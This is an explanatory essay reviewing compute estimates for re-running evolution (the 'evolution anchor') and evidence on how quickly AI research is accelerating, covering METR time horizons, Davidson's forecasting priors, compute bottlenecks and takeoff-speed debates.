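If all five are true, this much compute would be enough to produce human-level AI, though methods much more efficient than evolution might need far less. The limit is too low if simulating a suitable environment takes a lot of compute, or if humans evolved only through extraordinary luck.

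### Counting worms

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, used the argument in a 2020 report on when AI might change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Sempere, in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022), quotes her calculation, which multiplies three numbers:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

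The first neurons appeared about 600 million years (roughly 10^16 seconds) ago. The estimate for the number of animals alive at any time is the population of present-day nematodes, tiny worms estimated to number 10^20 to 10^22. Cotra assumed that a nematode's nervous system performs about 10,000 operations per second.

Larger brains add little to the total. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, today's 7 billion people (the figure Cotra used) perform 7 × 10^24, slightly less than the worms' 10^25. But the human population has been in the billions for only a tiny part of that history. Shulman and Bostrom put it at under 10 million before farming. Over 300,000 years, that many brains would have performed at most about 10^35 operations, a millionth of the total.

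Most of the 10^41 operations therefore took place in worms that weren't our ancestors. The human and nematode lineages separated at least 560 million years ago. Counting the worms makes sense if nobody could have predicted which lineage would lead to intelligence. But an engineer who tested for intelligence directly could drop a lineage that made no progress.

The result became the *evolution anchor*, one of six biological comparisons in Cotra's report. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* lists typical results for the other five: 10^27 FLOP from the computation in one human lifetime, 10^33 from the size of the genome, and 10^32 to 10^37 from three extrapolations for brain-sized neural networks. Cotra combined all six into one probability distribution, in which the evolution anchor had a weight of 10%, according to Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor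 in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023).

### Counting neurons

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had assumed 10^19 insects with 100,000 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 FLOP per second, and a physically realistic one takes 1.2 million. More detailed models could take up to 10,000 times as much as the realistic one, while models that treat whole groups of neurons as units might take only 1 to 10 FLOP per second per neuron.

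They then estimated that a computer would need 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second to simulate a billion years of this in one year, or 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. The lower end looks a thousand times too low, because their inputs give a total of at least 3 × 10^41 FLOP.

| | Cotra | Shulman and Bostrom |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at a time | 10^21 worms | 10^19 insects, plus others |
| Neurons | about 3 × 10^23 | 10^25 |
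| FLOP per neuron per second | about 30 | 1 to 10^10 |
| Seconds | 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 |
| Total FLOP, from these inputs | 10^41 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 |

The low end of the second range is close to Cotra's result, partly by coincidence, since the two methods count different animals. The high end is tens of billions of times larger because nobody knows how much of a neuron's detail matters to its computation. Ahuja and Schmidt note that published estimates for a human brain range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second.

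### Simulating a world

Both calculations cover only nervous systems. Sempere objects that neurons respond to their surroundings, so a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the surroundings too. A program that learns Go, for example, has to keep track of the board as well as run its own network. He can't say how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and gives a range from the video game Minecraft, at about 5 × 10^11 FLOP per second, to a planet with a realistic atmosphere.

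Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running one Minecraft world, or one existing model of the atmosphere, for the whole period would take at most about 4 × 10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to 10^41. But a single Minecraft world couldn't hold 10^21 worms. Giving the environment as much compute as the nervous systems would only double the total. Spread over Earth's surface, that compute comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP per second per square metre, enough to run Minecraft on every 25 square metres. If every worm needed its own Minecraft world, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. The total therefore depends on whether animals can share a world or each need a detailed one.

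A much larger estimate comes from *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, a post by a blogger called Meandering Moose. Selection acts on DNA, so a brain's activity matters to it only through survival and reproduction, just as a heart's does. The blogger concludes that a true upper limit has to include every molecule. Allowing one operation per second for each of 10^44 atoms gives 10^60 FLOP. (The post itself says 10^70, which Ahuja and Schmidt put down to a typing error.)

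A simulation of evolution doesn't need to include every atom, even though selection doesn't favour neurons over other cells. It needs a test that ranks candidate brains usefully. Breeding chess programs, for example, doesn't require simulating the wood of the pieces. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature. Evaluating a candidate there might also take far less computation than a brain performs in a lifetime. Giving the candidates robot bodies in the real world would avoid the simulation, but important steps of evolution might then take millions of years, as they did in nature.

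Ege Erdil started from energy instead of deciding what to simulate. Ahuja and Schmidt describe his calculation. Earth has an energy budget of about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, known as the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-23 joules at a temperature of 3 kelvin. At that limit, Earth's energy could erase about 10^47 bits a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

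- 2 to 3 powers of ten, because one FLOP takes 100 to 1,000 bit erasures
- 4 to 5, because real systems use far more energy than the minimum
- 2 to 3, because most of Earth's energy plays no part in evolution
- 2, because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3

He estimated about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. The reductions total 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the billion-year figure could be anywhere from 10^43 to 10^46 by the same reasoning.

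Ahuja and Schmidt consider this a more reliable upper limit on the computation that nervous systems performed, because scientists know Earth's energy budget fairly well. But the limit doesn't cover the computation needed to simulate an environment. Simulating a physical process can take far more energy than the process itself, so Earth's whole energy budget might not be enough to simulate Earth.

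### Was human evolution a lucky accident?

Any species that can ask how it evolved will find that evolution produced it, however unlikely that was. This is an *observer selection effect*. Shulman and Bostrom compare the possibility that intelligence like ours evolves on most planets with life to the possibility that it evolves on one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, any species that looks back will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet. If the second possibility is true, rerunning Earth's history once would almost certainly not produce intelligence like ours.

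Philosophers disagree about what we can infer from our own existence. Suppose ten people are created if a fair coin lands heads, and a thousand if it lands tails. Each person wakes in a numbered room, and you find yourself in one of the first ten. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random member of the group that exists. With heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but with tails only 1% are, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the *self-indication assumption*, your existence also favours possibilities with more people like you. This makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you see the room number, so afterwards the two are equally likely.

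The self-indication assumption makes it about 10^1000 times as likely that intelligence evolves easily as that it evolves with difficulty, because far more planets would have observers like us if it evolved easily. That would outweigh almost any evidence from biology. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the assumption also leads to other extreme conclusions. For example, anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like us would have to become certain of it.

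Under the self-sampling assumption, if we compare ourselves only with other evolved intelligent beings, our existence is no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. We need evidence that such beings wouldn't see automatically, such as *convergent evolution*, in which separate lineages develop the same ability. Octopuses, crows and elephants all have good memories and use tools, though the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Intelligent observers would exist even if no other lineage had become clever, so these cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a crow's brain didn't take extraordinary luck.

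The evidence doesn't cover the first or last steps toward human-level intelligence. The common ancestor already had neurons, which evolved only once according to Shulman and Bostrom, and no other living species has reached the human level. The lineages may also have shared some good luck. For example, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs may have allowed crows and elephants to evolve, as well as humans.

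A second kind of evidence is timing. Call a step in evolution *hard* if it would take longer, on average, than the whole period in which a planet can support life. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. So of the planets that complete all n steps while they are habitable, a fraction 0.8^n do so in the first 80% of that period. Humans appeared at about that point on Earth, with perhaps 1.1 billion of 5.5 billion habitable years left. The share of successful planets at least this early would be 21% with seven hard steps, about 1% with 20, and about one in 5 billion with 100. Human evolution therefore probably didn't depend on dozens of hard steps.

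We can learn almost nothing from this about how hard each step was. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates the problem with a person who has one hour to pick several locks by trial and error. If we hear only about successful attempts, a lock that would normally take 100 hours and one that would take a million years both appear to have taken a fraction of an hour.

Ahuja and Schmidt report that in Hanson's model, a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20, after some six hard steps. Simulating 10^20 separate Earths to make success likely would raise the compute estimate to 10^61 FLOP. Lengthening a single run would take far less compute, because the chance of success grows as t^n, where t is the length of the run and n is the number of hard steps. With six hard steps, the run would have to be about 10^(20/6), or roughly 2,000, times as long. With three steps,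 the low end of Hanson's range, it would have to be about 5 million times as long, and with twelve, about 46 times. Erdil concluded that the correction to the estimate is probably no more than a factor of a million.

He also argued that it might be zero. Hanson's hard steps are about 300 million years apart on average, so if the abilities that matter for general intelligence all arose in the last 10 million years, probably none of them was a hard step. Both conclusions depend on Hanson's model. If the true chance were one in 10^1000, six hard steps would require a run 10^167 times as long.

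### A search with no target

Other features of evolution suggest that 10^41 is far too high. Natural selection doesn't favour intelligence as such. Shulman and Bostrom note that a better brain uses more energy and often takes longer to mature, and that learning is less useful to animals that die young. Much of selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the arms race between immune systems and parasites. Mutations that have always been lethal keep recurring, and evolution can't use the effect of one mutation to predict that of a similar one. A programmer could avoid much of this waste and also set gradually harder tests. Shulman and Bostrom couldn't say whether this would reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 powers of ten.

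Gradients alone cut the computation more than 3,000-fold in a digit-recognition test by Zhang and colleagues. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would reduce the evolution anchor's weight from 10% to 3%.

These savings support the premise that our methods are at least as efficient as natural selection, but they don't prove it for every problem. Gradient descent has an advantage when small changes lead steadily towards better designs, but in some problems they don't. Nobody knows whether efficient learning, which evolution found and current models still lack, can be reached through such steady improvements.

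### Which brains the search can reach

Jennifer Lin, another critic whom Ahuja and Schmidt discuss, argues that the estimate leaves out the search for the right architecture. Brains have complicated feedback loops, and their wiring changes throughout life. The range of designs open to natural selection was therefore much wider than the range of neural networks in use in 2020. If a computer search covers only familiar networks, and none of them can support human-level intelligence, even 10^41 FLOP won't be enough.

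Lin suggested counting the possible architectures and estimating how long various methods would take to search them, with exhaustive search as the upper limit. That limit wouldn't be informative, since there are about 10^1,800,000,000 possible genomes of human length. A better reply is that simulated animals could carry genomes that determine how their brains grow, so each life would also test an architecture. But programmers would first have to write growth rules flexible enough to produce a human brain, and neither calculation includes the compute for growing brains.

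### Telescopes and eyes

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejects the comparison. We don't know how efficiently brains use computation, or how efficiently the first human-level AI will, so he sees no reason to expect the two to use similar amounts. *Moore's Law*, a wiki page that summarises the argument, gives the example of telescopes, which form images in the same way as eyes but differ from them by many orders of magnitude.

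Yudkowsky also argues that AI advances through new methods, such as the transformer design behind current language models, and that these can't be predicted by extrapolating from older methods. He would discard biological anchors altogether. In reply, Carl Shulman argued that software progress has depended mostly on hardware, because researchers soon find good algorithms for whatever compute becomes available. Lin, by contrast, thinks it possible that human-level AI needs a more efficient successor to deep learning, and that the breakthroughs could take well over 30 years.

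Yudkowsky's objection is strong against 10^41 as a best guess but weaker against it as an upper limit. The upper limit assumes only that something like evolution would work with that much compute if nobody found a better method, so AI need not resemble evolution. Whether that assumption is true depends on how much compute the environments need, the role of luck and the range of architectures.

### From 10^37 to 10^60

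Ahuja and Schmidt also revised Erdil's energy calculation. They replaced the Landauer limit with the efficiency of a human brain, or of a whole human body, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight produces less computation than a joule of food. This gave upper limits of 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's estimate. Their best guesses were much lower.

These figures are hard to reproduce using the method described. A brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second on 20 watts performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy would yield 2 × 10^47 FLOP, about 3 million times the higher limit. The result must therefore include large further reductions or a much lower figure for the brain, and its reliability depends on those choices.

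| What the estimate covers | FLOP |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human body (best guess) | 2 × 10^37 |
| Earth's energy, at the efficiency of a human brain (best guess) | 9 × 10^37 |
| Nervous systems, from Cotra's count of worms | 10^41 |
| Earth's energy, from the Landauer limit (Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Nervous systems, with an allowance for luck (Erdil) | 10^41 to 10^47 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | 10^60 |

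The estimates differ by 23 powers of ten, partly because some measure the computation that took place during evolution and others measure the computation that people would need to repeat it. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that critics of the anchor often fail to separate the two. The disagreement has only a modest effect on forecasts, however, because the anchor had little weight in Cotra's report. Sempere thought most readers should change their views on AI timelines by only 0.1% to 10% in response to his objection.

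### Ninety-four seconds of evolution

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, according to Our World in Data (December 2026). Such figures include later training as well as pretraining, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*. This is 14 powers of ten below 10^41. About half of all notable models, including many of the newest, have no published or estimated figure, but an undisclosed run 100 times as large would still be 12 powers of ten below 10^41.

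Cotra calculated that animals together performed 10^25 operations every second, so GPT-6 Astra's training equals 94 seconds of evolution. Ahuja and Schmidt made the same comparison for GPT-4, whose estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP equals about two seconds. Language models can write working programs and have helped to improve mathematical results that had stood for decades. Yet if abilities depended on compute in the way the anchor implies, Ahuja and Schmidt wrote, GPT-4 should be able to do only about as much as a nematode. The yardstick is wrong by many powers of ten as an estimate of how much compute particular abilities require.

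The comparison is somewhat biased against evolution, which started without any examples of intelligent behaviour. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so their training replaces part of evolution's search but also uses its results. Their low compute use therefore doesn't show that a search without human data would need equally little. Models also need far more text than a child does to learn a language. If human-like learning efficiency takes a long evolutionary search to find, the remaining progress could take more computation than the progress so far.

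The computation in a human lifetime has been a better guide. At 10^15 FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years. Cotra's lifetime anchor multiplies this by roughly a thousand, to 10^27, because artificial systems tend to be less efficient than biological ones. That almost equals GPT-6 Astra's training compute. The match doesn't confirm the anchor, because the anchor was meant to predict AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, which AI hasn't had yet.

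None of this refutes 10^41 FLOP as an upper limit, since an upper limit allows for success with less. But it makes the limit less useful, and using that much compute would be very difficult in itself. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, closing the gap of 14 powers of ten would take 20 years. Current AI chips perform very roughly 10^12 operations per joule, so 10^41 FLOP would use as much energy as Earth absorbs from the Sun in 25,000 years. Cotra's model assumes that better methods halve the requirement every two to three years, but by 2026 this would have reduced it by less than a factor of ten.

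Even unlimited energy and chips wouldn't make a rerun of evolution quick, because generations have to be simulated one after another. If our ancestors averaged one generation a year, 600 million generations separate us from the first animals with neurons. Simulating them at one second per generation would take 19 years.

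## What this implies for the pace of AI capabilities

AI is advancing fast on tasks whose results a computer can check, and AI systems now help speed up that progress. The software tasks that the best public models can complete have been getting about ten times longer each year. Progress could slow mainly because experiments take compute and time, and because work that no program can score is hard to judge.

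### Three ways to speed up research

AI research is itself a search. The candidates are ideas, such as a new training method, and a trial is an experiment that tests one on a model. Progress depends on how many trials researchers run in a year, how much they learn from each, and how good their ideas are.

Suppose a laboratory tests 100 ideas at once and adopts the one with the best result. The true values of the ideas follow a bell curve, and luck affects the results as much as true value does. On average, the adopted idea is 1.8 standard deviations better than the average proposal. Testing 1,000 ideas would raise this to 2.3, while testing the original 100 without any luck would raise it to 2.5. If the average proposal were one standard deviation better, 100 noisy tests would yield an idea 2.8 standard deviations above the original average. Extra trials help least in this example because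 the laboratory runs them all in one round.

### More compute, but larger trials

The fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI found in training compute measures the size of the largest trials rather than their number. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent findings, reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If a developer's capacity grew at that rate while its largest training runs grew fivefold, each year it could run only about half as many of them as the year before. It could still run 2.6 times as many experiments of a fixed size, though results from small models may not carry over to large ones.

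The leading developers have been getting around this limit by spending more. Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure grew about fourfold a year, from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Better methods also let developers get more from the same compute. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Combined with fivefold annual growth in compute, this would have the same effect as increasing compute 14-fold each year with unchanged methods. The estimate covers how well models predict text, and its data end in 2023, before developers began using large-scale reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

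### What falling prices measure

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, though the rate varies widely. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later, a rate of more than 80-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates ranging from 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

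These figures measure how quickly the price of an existing ability falls, not how quickly new abilities appear. Prices can fall because of better algorithms, cheaper chips or lower profit margins, and only better algorithms are an improvement in the search. Lower prices do make it possible to run many more agents, which can increase the number of research proposals even if the best model stays the same.

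### Tasks that take a person 27 hours

METR measures a model's ability by its *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, compared with about every seven months from 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026). The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

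A model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do everything a professional does in 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* draws its tasks mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and automatically scored. The people who set the human times didn't know the projects beforehand, so they probably took longer than an experienced employee would. A model's results also vary from task to task near its horizon. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on a third, always failed on a third and had mixed results on the rest.

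The trend in METR's time horizons looks more reliable than any single horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possible bias remains untested.

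Increasing task length by the same multiple doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to estimate how a task's difficulty for AI depends on how long it takes humans. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may therefore have looked more impressive than it was. This can't explain the growth since March 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

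AI models look less capable when measured on work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on tasks that models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks in the software that runs its models.

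Epoch AI looked for acceleration in AI progress and found it on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Progress may not have accelerated as much in other fields. Automatic scoring probably explains part of the difference, because developers can easily check answers in programming and mathematics and use the results as rewards in training.

Even people who study these trends closely have struggled to forecast them. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who devised the evolution anchor and now works at METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest horizon at the end of the year. In March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast already looked much too low, because a new model had reached about 12 hours (Cotra, 2026). The 27 hours measured in November is close to her original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

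### Counting years of failure

Another way to forecast AI is to treat research as a series of trials, each of which might have succeeded. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) does this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The method uses only the amount of effort so far and the fact that nobody has built AGI, and deliberately ignores how close researchers seem to be.

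The starting point is a rule by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose each year has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, and every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely at first. After n years of failure, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2). AI research began in 1956, so Davidson counted 64 failures by 2020, which gives 1/66 for the next year. The chance of failing for 16 more years is

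65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or 80%,

so the chance of AGI by 2036 comes to 20%.

Davidson rejected this result because Laplace's rule implies a 50% chance of success in the very first year. He replaced it with a first-year chance of 1/X, where X reflects how difficult the technology looked at the beginning. With his preferred strength of prior belief, the chance of success within the next m years after n failures is

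m/(X + n + m − 1).

The table applies the formula to different starting assumptions. The last column adds six more years of failure, because AI hasn't met Davidson's definition by the end of 2026.

| Chance of success in the first year | Chance by 2036, as seen in 2020 | Chance by 2036, as seen at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 9% | 6% |
| 1/300 | 4% | 3% |
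| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The estimate depends far more on the first-year chance of success than on the years of failure. If AGI seemed centuries away in 1956, 64 years without it are hardly surprising. Davidson chose 1/300 as his central value for the first-year chance by comparing AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists have tried to build, and he describes such choices as highly subjective.

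Davidson counted trials by calendar years, by growth in researchers' total working time, and by growth in the compute used for the largest systems. His central estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 were 4% when counting years, 8% when counting research work and 15% when counting compute. The compute estimate is the highest because he expected compute to grow quickly, which would mean many trials by 2036. If each doubling is one trial, fivefold annual growth produces 2.3 trials a year. Giving each method a weight of 30%, and AGI being impossible a weight of 10%, yields about 8%. This was his overall estimate in 2021, with a range from 1% to 18%.

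If a trial is a year, six years without AGI lower the estimate, as the table shows. But the method leaves out the evidence that has changed people's minds over those years. It counts a year in which AI writes working programs as a failure, just like a year in which AI can barely play chess. In this, it is like a search in which only the complete string scores, whereas real research keeps partial successes. Davidson argues that the trials needn't be literally independent, since the method can also represent beliefs about how much total effort AGI will take. He intended it as a starting point, to be revised in light of other evidence.

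In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that AI is much better at AI research, and improving faster, than he had realised, so he now expects AI research to be fully automated sooner. He changed his mind because of a study of how much AI speeds up the work at Anthropic.

### AI systems that help build their successors

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company's internal data. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), is that capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI doing research work and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of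 this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small trial that points in the same direction. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The trial compared two models rather than work with and without AI, and the task gives quick numerical feedback, which suits models well.

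If AI improves AI research and that research produces better AI, progress could keep accelerating. Davidson divides this feedback loop into three links. More capable models must supply more research labour, the extra labour must increase the total research effort, and the extra effort must produce more capable models. The second link depends on compute, because researchers need it to run experiments.

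Economists often describe such a combination with the formula

effort = labour^a × compute^(1 − a).

If a is one half, ten times as much labour with the same compute raises effort 3.2-fold, and doubling effort takes four times as much labour. In the extreme case of a strict bottleneck, effort depends only on the scarcer input, so extra labour achieves nothing once compute runs short. Davidson thinks the acceleration at Anthropic rules out a strict bottleneck, because labour growth sped up and compute growth did not, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. Some improvements may also appear only in larger models, and extra labour can't find these without larger training runs.

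Davidson therefore only moderately changed his estimate of the chance of an "intelligence explosion", in which progress keeps speeding up until AI far exceeds human ability. Even without one, he expects AI progress to become two to three times as fast once AI research is fully automated.

### Waiting for results

Speeding up one part of research has a limited effect if other parts stay slow. Suppose an experiment takes four days to plan and program and six days to run. If AI makes the planning and programming ten times faster, the cycle shrinks from 10 days to 6.4, so research speeds up by a factor of 1.56. Even if planning and programming took no time at all, the factor would be only 1.67. Running ten experiments in parallel lets researchers test more ideas in each round but doesn't shorten the six days before the next round can begin.

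Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, applied similar reasoning to the large increase in code at Anthropic. If other work were a strict bottleneck and had originally taken half of researchers' time, faster coding could at most double the amount of useful code. A larger increase would mean the bottleneck isn't strict, or that much of the extra code adds little. Other METR staff disagree with his modelling.

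OpenAI's figures show the same gap between activity and progress. According to a Chinese-language report for Wallstreetcn (Long Yue, 2026), by mid-August the company's research agents were running for 3.1 working days for every day a human researcher worked. Experiments per active experimenter were at their highest since records began in January 2025, although OpenAI's compute had also grown a lot. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such numbers suggest, because research has many potential bottlenecks (*Research acceleration*, 2026). People at the company still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

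Proposals may also be increasing faster than the compute available to test them. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw computing capacity. If developers keep splitting their chips between agents and experiments in the same proportions, the number of proposals per unit of experimental compute would nearly double every year.

Scientists in other fields already report something similar. *AI in Science* (Codreanu and colleagues, September 2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The paper concludes that the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing. However, these are researchers' impressions, and a longer backlog may just contain more weak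 hypotheses. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise expects the physical parts of scientific research to advance less than the digital parts, but also that a slow physical stage would give companies a strong incentive to speed it up.

### How good are the proposals?

Better proposals could make up for slow tests because fewer experiments would fail. In mathematics and programming, language models have already cut some searches from millions of trials to hundreds, but designing AI research is harder for them.

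Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one in a human-written paper the models had never seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of that method's gain, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of processor time. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

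Models can also draw the wrong lesson from a trial. When Epoch AI gave models some of its own work, they suggested promising research directions but had trouble turning them into workable experiments. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. An automated laboratory that made this mistake could base many later experiments on the false finding.

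In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any of the tasks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. This loses much of the benefit of trials that take few resources, because a search that stops at its first candidate neither compares alternatives nor improves on them. A developer could partly correct this by making agents produce and revise several designs, but someone or something would still have to recognise the best one.

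Neither set of results shows a fixed limit. The leading models averaged 65% against Epoch's standard in October, and Fable 5.2 averaged 82% in November. Models could reach the standard for some research tasks long before others. They already have for simple charts, which Epoch now partly automates.

### From apes to humans

Progress could also come in a sudden jump, if a small change in design made AI far more capable. Yudkowsky argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that human evolution is evidence for this. The human and chimpanzee lineages separated perhaps 7 million years ago, which is only about 1% of the time since the first neurons appeared. Human brains have since become about three times as large as those of chimpanzees, apparently without a fundamentally new design, yet only humans have built cities and spacecraft.

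Brains use a lot of energy, so selection would have stopped enlarging them if the benefits had quickly run out. Yudkowsky infers that returns to better brains did not diminish sharply as brains evolved. If a process that can't plan ahead produced better brains through modest changes, engineers might find a similar change in AI, and the system built just before it might look unimpressive.

However, theory alone can't rule out extensive changes in this short time. Seven million years is about 280,000 generations at 25 years each. At Hledík and colleagues' ceiling of 600 bits per generation, selection could have added about 21 megabytes of information to the genome, though the true amount was probably much smaller.

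Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, gave a different reply in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that evolution wasn't selecting for technological ability before humans, and that chimpanzees are bad at science because selection never favoured being good at it. Suppose an ability needs ten easy improvements, none of which helps an animal survive until it lives in groups where imitation is useful. Once it lives in such groups, selection can produce all ten in quick succession, and the ability seems to appear suddenly.

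AI developers, by contrast, constantly test their models for useful abilities, so they should find the easy improvements early. Christiano therefore expects a slightly worse version of any powerful system to arrive first and have large effects of its own. He made this measurable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

Yudkowsky's side has a good answer to the comparison with developers, which is that developers can select only for what they can measure. This is mostly text prediction and success on tasks with checkable answers. Choosing a good research direction is neither, so developers may have neglected this ability, much as evolution did not select apes for the ability to develop technology. Christiano's own mechanism would then allow rapid improvement once developers found a way to reward it. The two sides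 disagree partly about whether any important ability will remain neglected for long when so much money depends on it.

The most informative cases are therefore abilities that developers have worked on steadily for years. It would support Yudkowsky if a small design change suddenly brought several years' worth of progress on one of these, and Christiano if rapid gains came only where developers had just begun to train for an ability. The acceleration in programming and mathematics fits Christiano's view, since it followed the spread of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers can be checked.

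Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, noted that much larger training runs and much more reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. Time horizons were doubling about every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024, so progress was faster but did not break from the trend. This evidence mostly tests whether adding compute causes jumps, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is about changes in design.

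Mowshowitz reports that results from Anthropic's public models alone could be read as a single jump in 2026, at the model Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after. Including the company's unreleased models makes the results look like a continuing acceleration. People outside a company may therefore see a sudden jump where its researchers saw a series of smaller steps.
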